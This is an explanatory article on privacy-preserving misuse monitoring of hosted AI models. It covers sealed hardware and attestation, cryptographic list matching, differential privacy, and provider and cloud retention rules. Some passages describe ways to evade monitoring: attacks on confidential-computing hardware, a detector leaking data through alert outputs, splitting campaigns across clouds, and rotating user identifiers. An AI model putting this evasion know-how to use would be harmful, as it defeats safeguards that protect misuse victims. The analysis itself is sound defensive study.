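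Analysts were more cautious. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner told CBINEWS that designs like OpenAI's could make it easier for banks and healthcare companies to adopt AI, but advised them to check with their own lawyers. Willing thought keeping the monitoring data in a customer's own account would let the customer trust fewer outside companies, but wouldn't satisfy every rule about where data may go.

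Gogia made the sharpest criticism, that ZDR moves the work of investigating misuse to the customer rather than removing it. In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. That contrast is now out of date because, with EFS, Anthropic lets customers hold the case too. By its own description, Anthropic may receive less than OpenAI does.

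Gogia also warned that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record, and noted that OpenAI had never claimed it was. A company that suffers a break-in may need to prove months later what its agent did. Companies therefore have to decide for themselves which records to keep, for how long and in what form, even if the detector needs only a few weeks of them.

The customer also pays for part of the monitoring. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and for each time the software reads or moves the data. If the detector reread a 30-day window once a day, it would read each record 30 times. A more thorough detector could therefore cost the customer more, which gives some customers a reason to prefer a less thorough one.

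Moving the work to customers also divides the experience of doing it among many teams. Suppose 1,000 customers each receive ten alerts a week and one alert in 100 is real. A central team would see 100 real cases a week and would soon learn to recognise them. Each customer's team would see about one every ten weeks, after dismissing 99 false alarms. Reports from customers could give Anthropic some of that experience, but it has promised not to train its classifiers on the stored conversations.

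A large bank can handle this because it already has analysts watching for intruders at all hours. EFS was developed in consultation with such companies, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A firm of 20 lawyers has equally strict duties of confidentiality but perhaps only one person to look after its computers. If an alert about a stolen key arrives on Friday night, the intruder may keep using the key until Monday unless the provider steps in.

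## Sealed hardware and joint computation on data no one may read

Even when a customer holds its own records, the provider's servers process each prompt in readable form to answer it, and anyone who controls those servers could copy the prompt. Misuse spread over several customers also stays hidden if nobody compares their records. Sealed hardware could help with both problems. Cryptographic methods also let organisations find patterns in their combined records without showing those records to one another.

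### How sealed hardware works

Confidential computing relies on a processor that encrypts its working memory. The key stays inside the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Nvidia's recent graphics processors (GPUs) extend this protection to the large AI models they run.

The customer also needs to know which program is running inside. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even a single character. The processor then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed evidence is called attestation.

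*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open research system that runs language models this way. A request goes through these steps:

1. The sealed machine creates a pair of keys when it starts. The private key never leaves the machine, and the attestation vouches for the public one.
2. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the program's hash with the one it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
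3. The customer's software uses the public key to agree on a session key with the machine, and encrypts the prompt.
4. The machine decrypts the prompt inside the sealed memory and runs the model.
5. The machine wipes the prompt and the model's half-processed version of it, then returns the encrypted answer.

Attestation can protect stored data too. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a sealed environment in which private data or a proprietary model becomes usable only after attestation succeeds. A bank could keep a month of encrypted records and have its key server release the key only to an approved version of the provider's misuse detector. The detector would read the records inside the sealed environment and send out a safety signal, such as a misuse category and severity.

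Even a short signal can leak content. If each request produces either no alert or one of 15 combinations of category and severity, there are 16 possible outputs, which carry four bits. A 16-character password takes up 128 bits, so a detector designed to leak data could transmit one over 32 requests. Limiting the detector to one alert a day would extend that to about a month. An auditor could check ordinary code for this kind of leak, but it is much harder to rule out in a neural network with billions of learned numbers.

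A sealed detector could also compare records from different customers. In the earlier credit-union example, the bank, the law firm and the attackers' software company would have to release their records to the same detector. It could detect that the probing, the emails and the login page had the same target, and give the provider only the three account names. But the law firm would have to let its clients' secrets into a machine that also processes other companies' records, and trust that only the alert came out.

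### OpenAI's Private Inference

On 25 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. According to OpenAI's product page, as reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), the product combines confidential computing with strict, verifiable controls to isolate customers' data while the model runs. It is still in alpha and has no published price. OpenAI markets it as a companion to Private Safety Processing.

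Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reported that OpenAI was adding confidential-computing capacity for a wider release but had given no date. The company's plans extend beyond business customers; OpenAI wrote in a job advertisement that its Private Computing team was working on ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices, so that users' data would remain private "even from OpenAI".

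Neither 凤凰网 nor Faisal explains where the safety checks run. If OpenAI can't read a prompt, the classifiers that now check each request would have to move inside the sealed environment, along with whatever looks for patterns across requests.

Apple has run a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for the AI on an iPhone. Apple publishes the software images that its servers run so that outsiders can inspect them, although *OpenPcc* points out that outsiders can't rebuild all of the software from its source code. Google's Private AI Compute uses AMD processors and Google's own AI chips. Google hasn't published the system's software for inspection.

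*OpenPcc* objects that Apple both runs the service and makes the hardware that attests to it. A customer who distrusts Apple therefore gains little from Apple's attestation. The paper makes the same objection to Google, but its own comparison table lists Google as separating the two roles. A provider that rents or buys Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware partly avoids the problem, because another company signs the attestation.

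Apple's system would also be a poor model for detecting misuse. It sends requests through an outside relay so that the server can't link them to a user's network address. This protects someone asking about an illness, but it removes the metadata a provider would use to link accounts. A service for businesses could seal the content and still record which customer sent each request.

A provider that holds no readable user data also has less to hand over in a lawsuit. OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in the New York Times' copyright suit, according to the blog post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. The same post warns that sealed systems don't offer the guarantees of end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the hardware makers, the network operators and the abuse monitoring.

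### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers keep finding ways into sealed hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, cites attacks that researchers presented at one leading security conference in 2024, 2025 and 2026. 凤凰网's description of the new products as a move from promising not to look at data to being unable to look is therefore too strong.

Some attacks require physical access to the machine. Battering RAM uses a cheap device, placed between the processor and its memory, that evades the processor's startup checks. TEE.fail monitors the encrypted traffic to newer memory chips. On Intel machines, it recovered the key that certifies a machine as genuine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) summarises these attacks and adds a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys.

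Stealing such a key is worse than reading one machine's memory, because the thief can run any program on an unprotected computer and sign evidence that it is the approved program running on a sealed one. The customer's software would accept the signature and send its prompts to the thief. With AMD's secret, the thief could also make a machine with old, vulnerable firmware look up to date.

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying they did not design these products to resist physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Researchers often make the same exclusion. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about how a model was built or run, excludes attacks on memory connections and swapped GPUs from its threat model. AMD has fixed related flaws only selectively, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*.

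How much physical attacks on sealed hardware matter depends on whom the customer fears. The hardware protects a bank well against a remote hacker or a reviewer who reads transcripts out of curiosity, even if someone with physical access can defeat it. It protects the bank less against the provider, because the provider or its data-centre operator can reach the machines. A government that can order the provider to hand over data might also be able to order it to install a device to defeat the hardware.

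### Matching lists without sharing them

Organizations can sometimes use cryptography instead of a sealed machine to compare private data. Suppose a bank, a law firm and a hospital have each found suspicious network addresses in their agents' records. An address on two lists would suggest a common attacker, but none of them wants to reveal its whole list.

Exchanging hashes of the addresses would give little protection, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. A computer that tried ten million a second would hash them all in about seven minutes and could then recover the addresses on every list.

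Private set intersection lets the three find the addresses they share while hiding the rest. One method works like a box with three padlocks, which looks the same whatever order people lock it in. Each tenant chooses a secret number. To lock a hash h with the secret a, it computes

h^a mod p

where p is a large prime number and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. The order of the locks makes no difference, because (h^a)^b and (h^b)^a are equal.

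Each list passes through all three tenants and returns to its owner with its entries in the same order. The owners then shuffle the locked values and publish them. A small example uses p = 23 and the secrets 3 for the bank, 5 for the law firm and 7 for the hospital.

| Tenant | Suspicious addresses | Their hashes | After all three locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | A, B, C | 4, 9, 13 | 2, 3, 6 |
| Law firm | A, D, E | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 18, 16 |
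| Hospital | A, B, F | 4, 9, 8 | 2, 3, 13 |

For address A, the bank computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18 after division by 23. The law firm raises 18 to the fifth power, which leaves 3, and the hospital raises 3 to the seventh, which leaves 2. The law firm's and hospital's copies of A also end up as 2, so all three tenants learn that they share A. The bank and the hospital also learn that they share B. No tenant can reverse the remaining values without the other tenants' secrets, provided that p has hundreds of digits instead of two. A stricter version would reveal only A, the address on every list.

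This works well for evidence that someone has already recognised as suspicious. In the credit-union example, the law firm had no alert, so it would have had nothing to list. Changing and shared addresses cause the same problems here as in linking accounts.

A dishonest participant can learn from the matches. The attackers' software company could list its own servers and find out which ones another tenant had noticed. The provider could limit this by capping the length of lists and telling only vetted tenants about matches, but then unvetted tenants would get less help.

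### Adding up counts and training together

Secure aggregation reveals a total without revealing the individual numbers. Each pair of tenants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. The bank and the law firm might agree on 40, the bank and the hospital on 17, and the law firm and the hospital on 8.

| Tenant | Alerts about the credit union | Number it sends to the provider |
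|---|---|---|
| Bank | 5 | 5 + 40 + 17 = 62 |
| Law firm | 0 | 0 − 40 + 8 = −32 |
| Hospital | 1 | 1 − 17 − 8 = −24 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

The random numbers cancel, and the provider learns only that there were six alerts. As with secret sharing, real systems use remainders.

Joint computation could restore some of the benefit of adding up weak signals. In the earlier example, a campaign's 20 accounts produced about six flags in total, although most accounts produced none. If the accounts belonged to different tenants, the provider could learn the total without seeing any tenant's count. But it would need a reason to group those 20 accounts, such as a shared payment card. An attacker could also falsely report zero flags, unless a sealed detector did the counting.

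Federated learning applies the same idea to training a detector. Each tenant trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the detector's internal numbers, which the provider averages. Secure aggregation can hide each tenant's changes inside that average. This would help with customer-run reviews, where each security team sees too few real cases to learn from.

A jointly trained detector still reads one tenant's records at a time. It might get better at recognising a phishing email, but it can't link the email in one tenant's records to the login page in another's. A malicious tenant could also train its copy of the detector to ignore the tenant's own methods, and the provider would struggle to spot this if it couldn't inspect individual contributions.

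Some forms of encryption let a computer run a whole model on text it can't read, without special hardware, but they are far too slow at present. *OpenPcc* cites one system, THOR, that produces about 0.2 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second, so a 500-token answer would take over 40 minutes. Matching lists and adding counts require much less computation, but leave out most of the content.

### What banks gained from a wider view

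Banks have a similar problem, because money launderers move funds through several banks so that each sees only part of the route. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, tested joint detection in *Project Aurora* (2023), using artificial payment records that contained known laundering schemes. It compared what a detector could find from the records of one bank, all the banks in a country, and banks in several countries.

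Detection improved as the analysis covered more of the payment network. The BIS reported that analysing payment networks across banks found up to three times as many schemes as the usual method, in which each bank applies fixed rules to its own records, and produced up to 80 per cent fewer false positives. If a system caught 20 of 100 schemes and raised 10,000 false alarms, these gains would at best bring it to 60 schemes and 2,000 false alarms, and the share of alarms that were real would rise from about 0.2 per cent to 2.9 per cent.

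Wider access to records doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the comparison also replaced fixed rules with better software. The data was artificial, so the researchers knew about every scheme and could count the ones they missed, which they couldn't do with real payments. But they had also decided what laundering would look like, and real criminals would adapt to a new detector.

AI providers would probably gain less than Aurora's result suggests. Payment records have a common format, and each transfer identifies the sending and receiving accounts, so software can follow money from bank to bank. Prompts rarely contain such links. The result may apply best to campaigns in which agents in different tenants contact the same target or use the same stolen credentials.

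In 2020 five Dutch banks, including ING, ABN AMRO and Rabobank, founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to search their combined payment data for money laundering. They replaced customers' identities with codes before pooling the data. When the government proposed a law to support joint monitoring on a larger scale, the Dutch data protection authority objected that it would amount to mass surveillance by banks. A 2024 European Union regulation then restricted such sharing largely to higher-risk customers, and the banks decided to stop the joint monitoring in that form.

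Besides the risk that somebody would read the data, the authority objected that searching every customer's payments treats all of them as possible suspects. Better encryption wouldn't change that, so a sealed detector that compared all tenants' prompts could face the same objection, even if it worked perfectly and no person ever read them.

### Why differential privacy can't support a ban

A shared total can still reveal information about a single contributor. If the provider publishes the number of tenants with phishing alerts before and after one tenant joins, the difference reveals whether the new tenant had an alert. Differential privacy prevents this by limiting how much any one contributor can affect a result.

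Take two sets of records, D and D′, that differ only in one tenant's data. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, replacing all of one tenant's records can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely.

A count of tenants is usually protected by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, so with ε = 1 the published count is typically off by about one. A provider could easily see the number of tenants with phishing alerts rise from 400 to 600, and could warn customers or improve its classifier. The protection also weakens for groups. If 20 tenants act together, the limit on their combined effect is e^(20ε), so a large campaign can show up in the totals even though no single member does.

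Now suppose the result is a decision whether to flag one particular tenant. The provider wants to flag a guilty tenant 90 per cent of the time, and so miss it 10 per cent of the time. With ε = 1, the formula limits the chance of not flagging an innocent tenant to e × 10 per cent, or about 27 per cent. The provider would therefore have to flag at least about 73 per cent of innocent tenants.

Reducing wrongful flags to one in 10,000 would require e^ε to be at least 0.9 / 0.0001, or 9,000, which means an ε of about 9.1. At that level, a tenant's records can make a result 9,000 times more likely, so the tenant has very little privacy left. A better detector can't avoid this, because differential privacy limits how much results can differ between guilty and innocent records, and a ban depends on that difference.

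Differential privacy therefore suits reports on trends, and it can limit what a jointly trained detector reveals about any tenant's records. Enforcement needs a separate method that can identify an account. Anthropic faced a milder form of this conflict with Clio. The version used for enforcement omits the minimum group sizes that protect individuals in the research version.

### Cost, updates and alerts nobody can open

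Sealed hardware now slows computation much less than it used to. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with its protections on and off. With them on, serving a model with 229 billion parameters was about 1.5 per cent slower on four GPUs and 3 per cent slower on eight.

Standard software, however, lost 30 to 40 per cent of its performance in some set-ups. With the protections on, sending the GPU one instruction took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, and a system that doesn't bundle its instructions sends many for each word it generates. Bundling them removed nearly all of the added delay.

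Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low overhead figures, but they were open about what they didn't measure. They tested one machine with eight GPUs. A provider that spreads a model over many machines also has to protect the traffic between them, which they described as harder. They didn't measure the overhead of attestation. *OpenPcc* found that attestation adds only a few milliseconds per request if the customer's software reuses a recent check, though it tested a much smaller model. Nobody has published comparable figures for a leading model serving millions of requests.

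Engineers also lose some of their usual tools. Nvidia's protected mode disables detailed performance tracing because the traces could leak data. A fault that appears only with real customers' prompts could take much longer to find.

Every change to the detector changes its hash, so each customer must approve an update before releasing its keys to the new version. Even if the provider has a fix within a day of a new attack, customers that take a week to approve it will either run the old detector or lose service in the meantime. They could agree in advance to accept any version the provider signs, but then they would be relying on the provider's promise again.

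A public log of approved versions would be a reasonable compromise. Customers could accept updates automatically, and auditors could check the log later for a version that searched for something improper. The provider could also keep the program fixed and update only a list of patterns. That would be faster, but someone would need to audit the list.

The hardest case is an alert about a customer that refuses to cooperate. As with the franking codes, the provider can't treat a refusal as proof of misuse.

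A more capable model inside the sealed environment could review all the data behind the alert again. In the earlier arithmetic, a review that wrongly confirmed one innocent group in 1,000 made a weak classifier useful, but the provider would have to know that its reviewer was that accurate. It could plant artificial campaigns to estimate how many the reviewer misses. To count the innocent customers the reviewer wrongly flags, somebody would have to read a sample of real cases. Those might come from customers who had agreed to it, but such customers are unlikely to resemble the ones who refuse.

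The provider could instead split a decryption key between itself, the customer and an independent reviewer, so that any two of them could open a flagged session. The provider and the reviewer could then investigate without the customer's consent, and an innocent customer could clear its name. But a court could also order the provider and the reviewer to use their shares, and the customer could no longer tell its own clients that nobody else can read their data.

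## Requests that pass through clouds and resellers

Many customer requests pass through several companies, each of which sees and keeps different information. Sealed hardware and customer-held records are both designed for requests that a single company answers.

Suppose one of the intruders opens an account with a writing app and asks for a polite email telling a credit union's staff to log in again. The small company that makes the app uses Claude Fable through Amazon Bedrock, where AWS sells access to models from several developers.

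| Company | What it sees | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Writing app | The intruder's email address, payment card, network address and whole conversation | Whatever its own policy allows |
| AWS | The app company's account and payment details, the prompt and the answer | The prompt and answer, for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | No prompts or answers, under AWS's current terms | No prompts or answers |

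AWS normally sees the network address of the app's server, not the intruder's. The app company therefore has the best evidence for linking accounts, while AWS has the text from every app that uses Fable on Bedrock. Anthropic probably knows the most about how people misuse Claude, but it receives neither the text nor the evidence for linking accounts.

### What Amazon keeps

Amazon's terms were different when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. According to the launch version of AWS's *Data retention*, customers could use the model only if they chose the "provider_data_share" setting, which let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that data from all earlier models had stayed inside AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that without this separation Bedrock was just Anthropic's own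 service "with fewer features".

AWS has since reversed the arrangement. The November version of its *Data retention* guide calls the old setting "legacy" and states that Bedrock doesn't share content with model developers. Fable customers now have to accept review by AWS instead. The guide doesn't explain the change or say whether Anthropic received any prompts before it.

AWS's two guides also differ on what its staff may read. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic flagged by a classifier, but the newer retention guide allows AWS to review any Fable request. A law firm would want to know which rule applies under its contract.

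The rules depend on the model:

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps for abuse detection |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days |
| Most OpenAI models | Flagged prompts and answers, for up to 30 days |
| Four openly released OpenAI models | Exempt from the rule for other OpenAI models |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing, whichever setting the customer chooses |

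The last row matters because nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's September threat report involved models weaker than Fable. If those attackers had used Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, neither AWS nor Anthropic would have had the text of their requests to investigate, though AWS could still have run automated checks as the requests arrived.

Customers that qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards get zero data retention for Fable on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. AWS plans to let them use their own storage and encryption keys, but under the October version of its terms, AWS will resume 30-day retention when that period ends.

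If AWS suspects abuse, it emails the address on the customer's account to ask for an explanation. It may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't reply, so the writing app could lose access to its model if nobody reads the email.

### Google and Microsoft

Google monitors its own models more lightly than it monitors other developers' most capable models. For most Gemini models, if Google's classifiers flag a prompt as suspicious, the company may store it for up to 90 days and its staff may read it. But customers with a negotiated master agreement, usually large companies, are exempt by default.

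Google stores every prompt and answer for up to 30 days when a customer uses Claude Fable, Claude Mythos or any of four families of OpenAI models. A master agreement doesn't remove this requirement, but a customer can ask the model developer to approve zero data retention. A large bank may therefore leave more records on Google's servers when it uses Claude Fable than when it uses Gemini.

Google applies a third set of rules to a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on hacking. It keeps the logs in the customer's own environment and breaks the text into "anonymized shingles" to study patterns of use. Shingles are short, overlapping runs of words or characters, and two texts that share many of them are probably near copies. Comparing shingles could reveal the same prompt repeated across many accounts without anyone reading it, but Google doesn't say whether it compares them across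 customers.

Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the contract for other developers' most capable models, comes closer to allowing such comparisons. It lets Google store prompts outside the customer's account and "aggregate data" for safety purposes. But it defines those purposes in terms of the customer's own project, so a customer could argue that Google may not search that customer's prompts for information about anyone else. Google also requires resellers to put equivalent duties in some customers' contracts and to let Google enforce them directly, but the records of requests don't pass from company to company along with those duties.

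It's unclear whether Anthropic receives any of this data. Google still tells customers they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google Cloud. Google's instructions may be out of date, since they resemble the rule AWS dropped. Google also sells a version of the service that Anthropic manages, where Anthropic handles the data under the same policy as on its own API.

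Microsoft's arrangement for Claude is nearly the opposite of Amazon's. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates Claude even when it runs on Microsoft's machines, and reviews the flagged content. It stores that content on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, but keeps classifier scores and identifiers on its own systems. Fable runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure. InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, "a big Dutch bank", had banned Claude through Foundry over such concerns.

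Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Foundry, and OpenAI can't see the prompts. When Microsoft's software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, usually by another AI model. Human reviewers look up individual requests by ID in a store that Microsoft separates by customer and by region. Looking up requests by ID works for checking a suspicious request, but it seems poorly suited to searching every customer's records for a credit union's name. Approved customers can switch off storage and human review.

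### One campaign on two clouds

A cloud company and a model developer each see only part of an attacker's activity. AWS could notice an attacker who uses both Claude and an OpenAI model on Bedrock, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could see both uses. Anthropic could notice an attacker who uses Claude both directly and through Microsoft. If an attacker uses Claude through Amazon for half of a job and through Google for the other half, probably nobody can read both halves.

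The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much splitting requests across clouds weakens detection. With all of a campaign's accounts linked, an alarm set at six flags caught 55 of 100 campaigns and raised 16,600 false alarms. Suppose that every campaign and every innocent group now sends half its requests through each of two clouds. On each cloud, a campaign would then produce an average of three flags and an innocent group an average of one.

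If each cloud raises an alarm at four flags, at least one of them catches 58 of the 100 campaigns. That is slightly better than before, but the number of false alarms more than doubles, to about 38,000 across the two clouds. Both clouds catch the same campaign only 12 times. In the other 46 cases, the attackers lose access to one cloud and can keep using the other.

None of the published cases described earlier clearly involved two clouds. But attackers already switch between stolen keys and between pools of accounts, and switching clouds wouldn't be much harder.

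### Identifying the end user

If AWS suspends a writing app to stop an intruder, every other user of the app loses access too. OpenAI asks companies that build on its models to avoid this by sending a safety identifier with each request. Each user keeps the same identifier, such as a hash of their email address. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID.

The identifier is optional, but leaving it out is risky. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that OpenAI rates as High or Critical for hacking ability. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation, apparently for seven days unless an appeal succeeds. If the organisation sends identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. In an app with 50,000 users and no identifiers, one attacker could interrupt the service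 for everyone else.

The same thresholds apply to customers with ZDR, so OpenAI must keep some count of their suspicious activity even though it doesn't store their prompts. It may also block individual suspicious requests from these customers.

In biology and chemistry, the penalty for one user can be harsher. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks the user's identifier completely, and it says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A student blocked by mistake would need a new identifier from the app, as would an attacker trying to get around a block. OpenAI asks apps to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

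Anthropic also lets companies optionally send hashed user IDs, and it has added a more detailed system. With Anthropic's *User Profiles*, an app can register each of its customers and attach the profile to their requests. *Create User Profile* has fields for the customer's country, sign-up date, and hashed name and email address. Companies that buy Claude through a reseller have a separate type of profile.

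If a reseller used these profiles honestly, Anthropic could ban one buyer without banning the reseller's other customers. But every detail is optional, and Anthropic doesn't verify what the reseller enters, so a dishonest reseller could easily invent profiles.

Anthropic can check some users more directly, because an app can send a customer a link to Anthropic's Verification Portal. A customer's profile can also record whether Anthropic has approved them for a programme such as one for cybersecurity work. This gives honest security testers a reason to identify themselves, but attackers can choose not to take part.

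Attackers who run an app could give every request a new user identifier, so that each user seemed to make only one. The organisation's total number of requests would still rise, and the provider could suspend the whole organisation. Identifiers are therefore more useful for sparing innocent users than for catching attackers who control the app.

User identifiers such as email addresses also reduce privacy, even when apps hash them. If two apps hash the same email address in the same way, they produce the same code. A provider could use the matching codes to catch an intruder who asked one app for a login page and another for the emails, but also to connect an innocent person's medical questions in one app with their legal questions in another. A company that already has a list of email addresses could work out whose code it has received, as with hashed network addresses.

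An app can avoid this by hashing a random internal number instead, but then the provider can't link the user's activity across apps. OpenAI accepts either kind of hash, and its developer guides don't describe comparing them across organisations. Anthropic's profiles aren't covered by zero data retention (ZDR), so Anthropic keeps them until the app deletes them.

Some apps use a gateway, a service that passes requests to models from several developers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that its gateway forwards the same identifier to whichever company handles the request, even if the first model fails and the gateway tries another. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore receive the same identifier for the same intruder, but they would have to compare records to find out.

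### Sharing warnings between developers

Model developers do sometimes warn each other, as OpenAI did when it tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan account that wrote political posts.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provides a more formal channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later, so it includes all three cloud companies discussed here and the developers of Claude and GPT. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Neither the Forum nor its members appear to have published how many campaigns the agreement has helped to expose.

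A warning can be useful without including a customer's conversation. It could contain a network address, a fake company's domain or a distinctive instruction, such as the one Alibaba used to extract Claude's reasoning. Companies could also use the matching methods described earlier to compare lists without revealing every entry.

In the two-cloud example, sharing warnings could raise the number of campaigns stopped at both clouds from 12 to as many as 58 out of 100. This assumes that a cloud that catches its half of a campaign always warns the other, and that the warning always works. The remaining 42 would continue because neither cloud would have detected them.

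The companies would need to confirm each case before sharing it. The two clouds raise about 38,000 false alarms in that example, and sharing them all would spread one company's mistakes to the other. An innocent freelancer might then lose access to several services at once and have to appeal to companies that never saw the original evidence.

US antitrust law doesn't generally prohibit such warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing a list of malicious network addresses would fit that description well. A joint decision to refuse a particular customer would be riskier, especially if the customer were a competitor, as the companies accused of copying Claude are. Developers can reduce the risk by sharing evidence but deciding separately whom to ban.

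Privacy law also permits some data sharing. Under the GDPR, though, a network address or hashed email address can be personal data, so the limits on storing data described earlier apply to sharing it too. Contracts may be stricter. AWS promises not to share retained prompts with model developers, and Microsoft promises not to make customers' prompts available to OpenAI, but neither promise clearly rules out a warning that contains none of the customer's text.

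### Models that anyone can run

These measures don't work on a model that an attacker runs on their own computer. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't see what users ask, suspend their access or take the model back. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Mali's phone-interception system, which runs on local models, kept operating after Anthropic's ban.

Amazon may have exempted four of OpenAI's open models because an attacker whom AWS blocked from one of them could download the same model and carry on elsewhere.

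Monitoring a hosted model mainly prevents harm that an attacker couldn't do as easily with an open one. If an open model can write the credit-union email just as well, banning the intruder from the writing app may delay them by only an afternoon. A ban matters more if the attack depends on hacking skills that no open model has.

Monitoring is still useful despite open models, even for easier tasks. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and some expertise, and many of the criminals in the threat reports used commercial services even though open models were available. Catching them also let providers warn victims and learn how the attacks worked.

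The benefit of monitoring a model shrinks as open models catch up with it, while the loss of privacy stays the same. This supports Anthropic's decision to apply 30-day retention only to its most capable models. It also suggests that Anthropic should stop applying it to a model once open models can do the same harm, but its retention policy sets no date or test for doing so.
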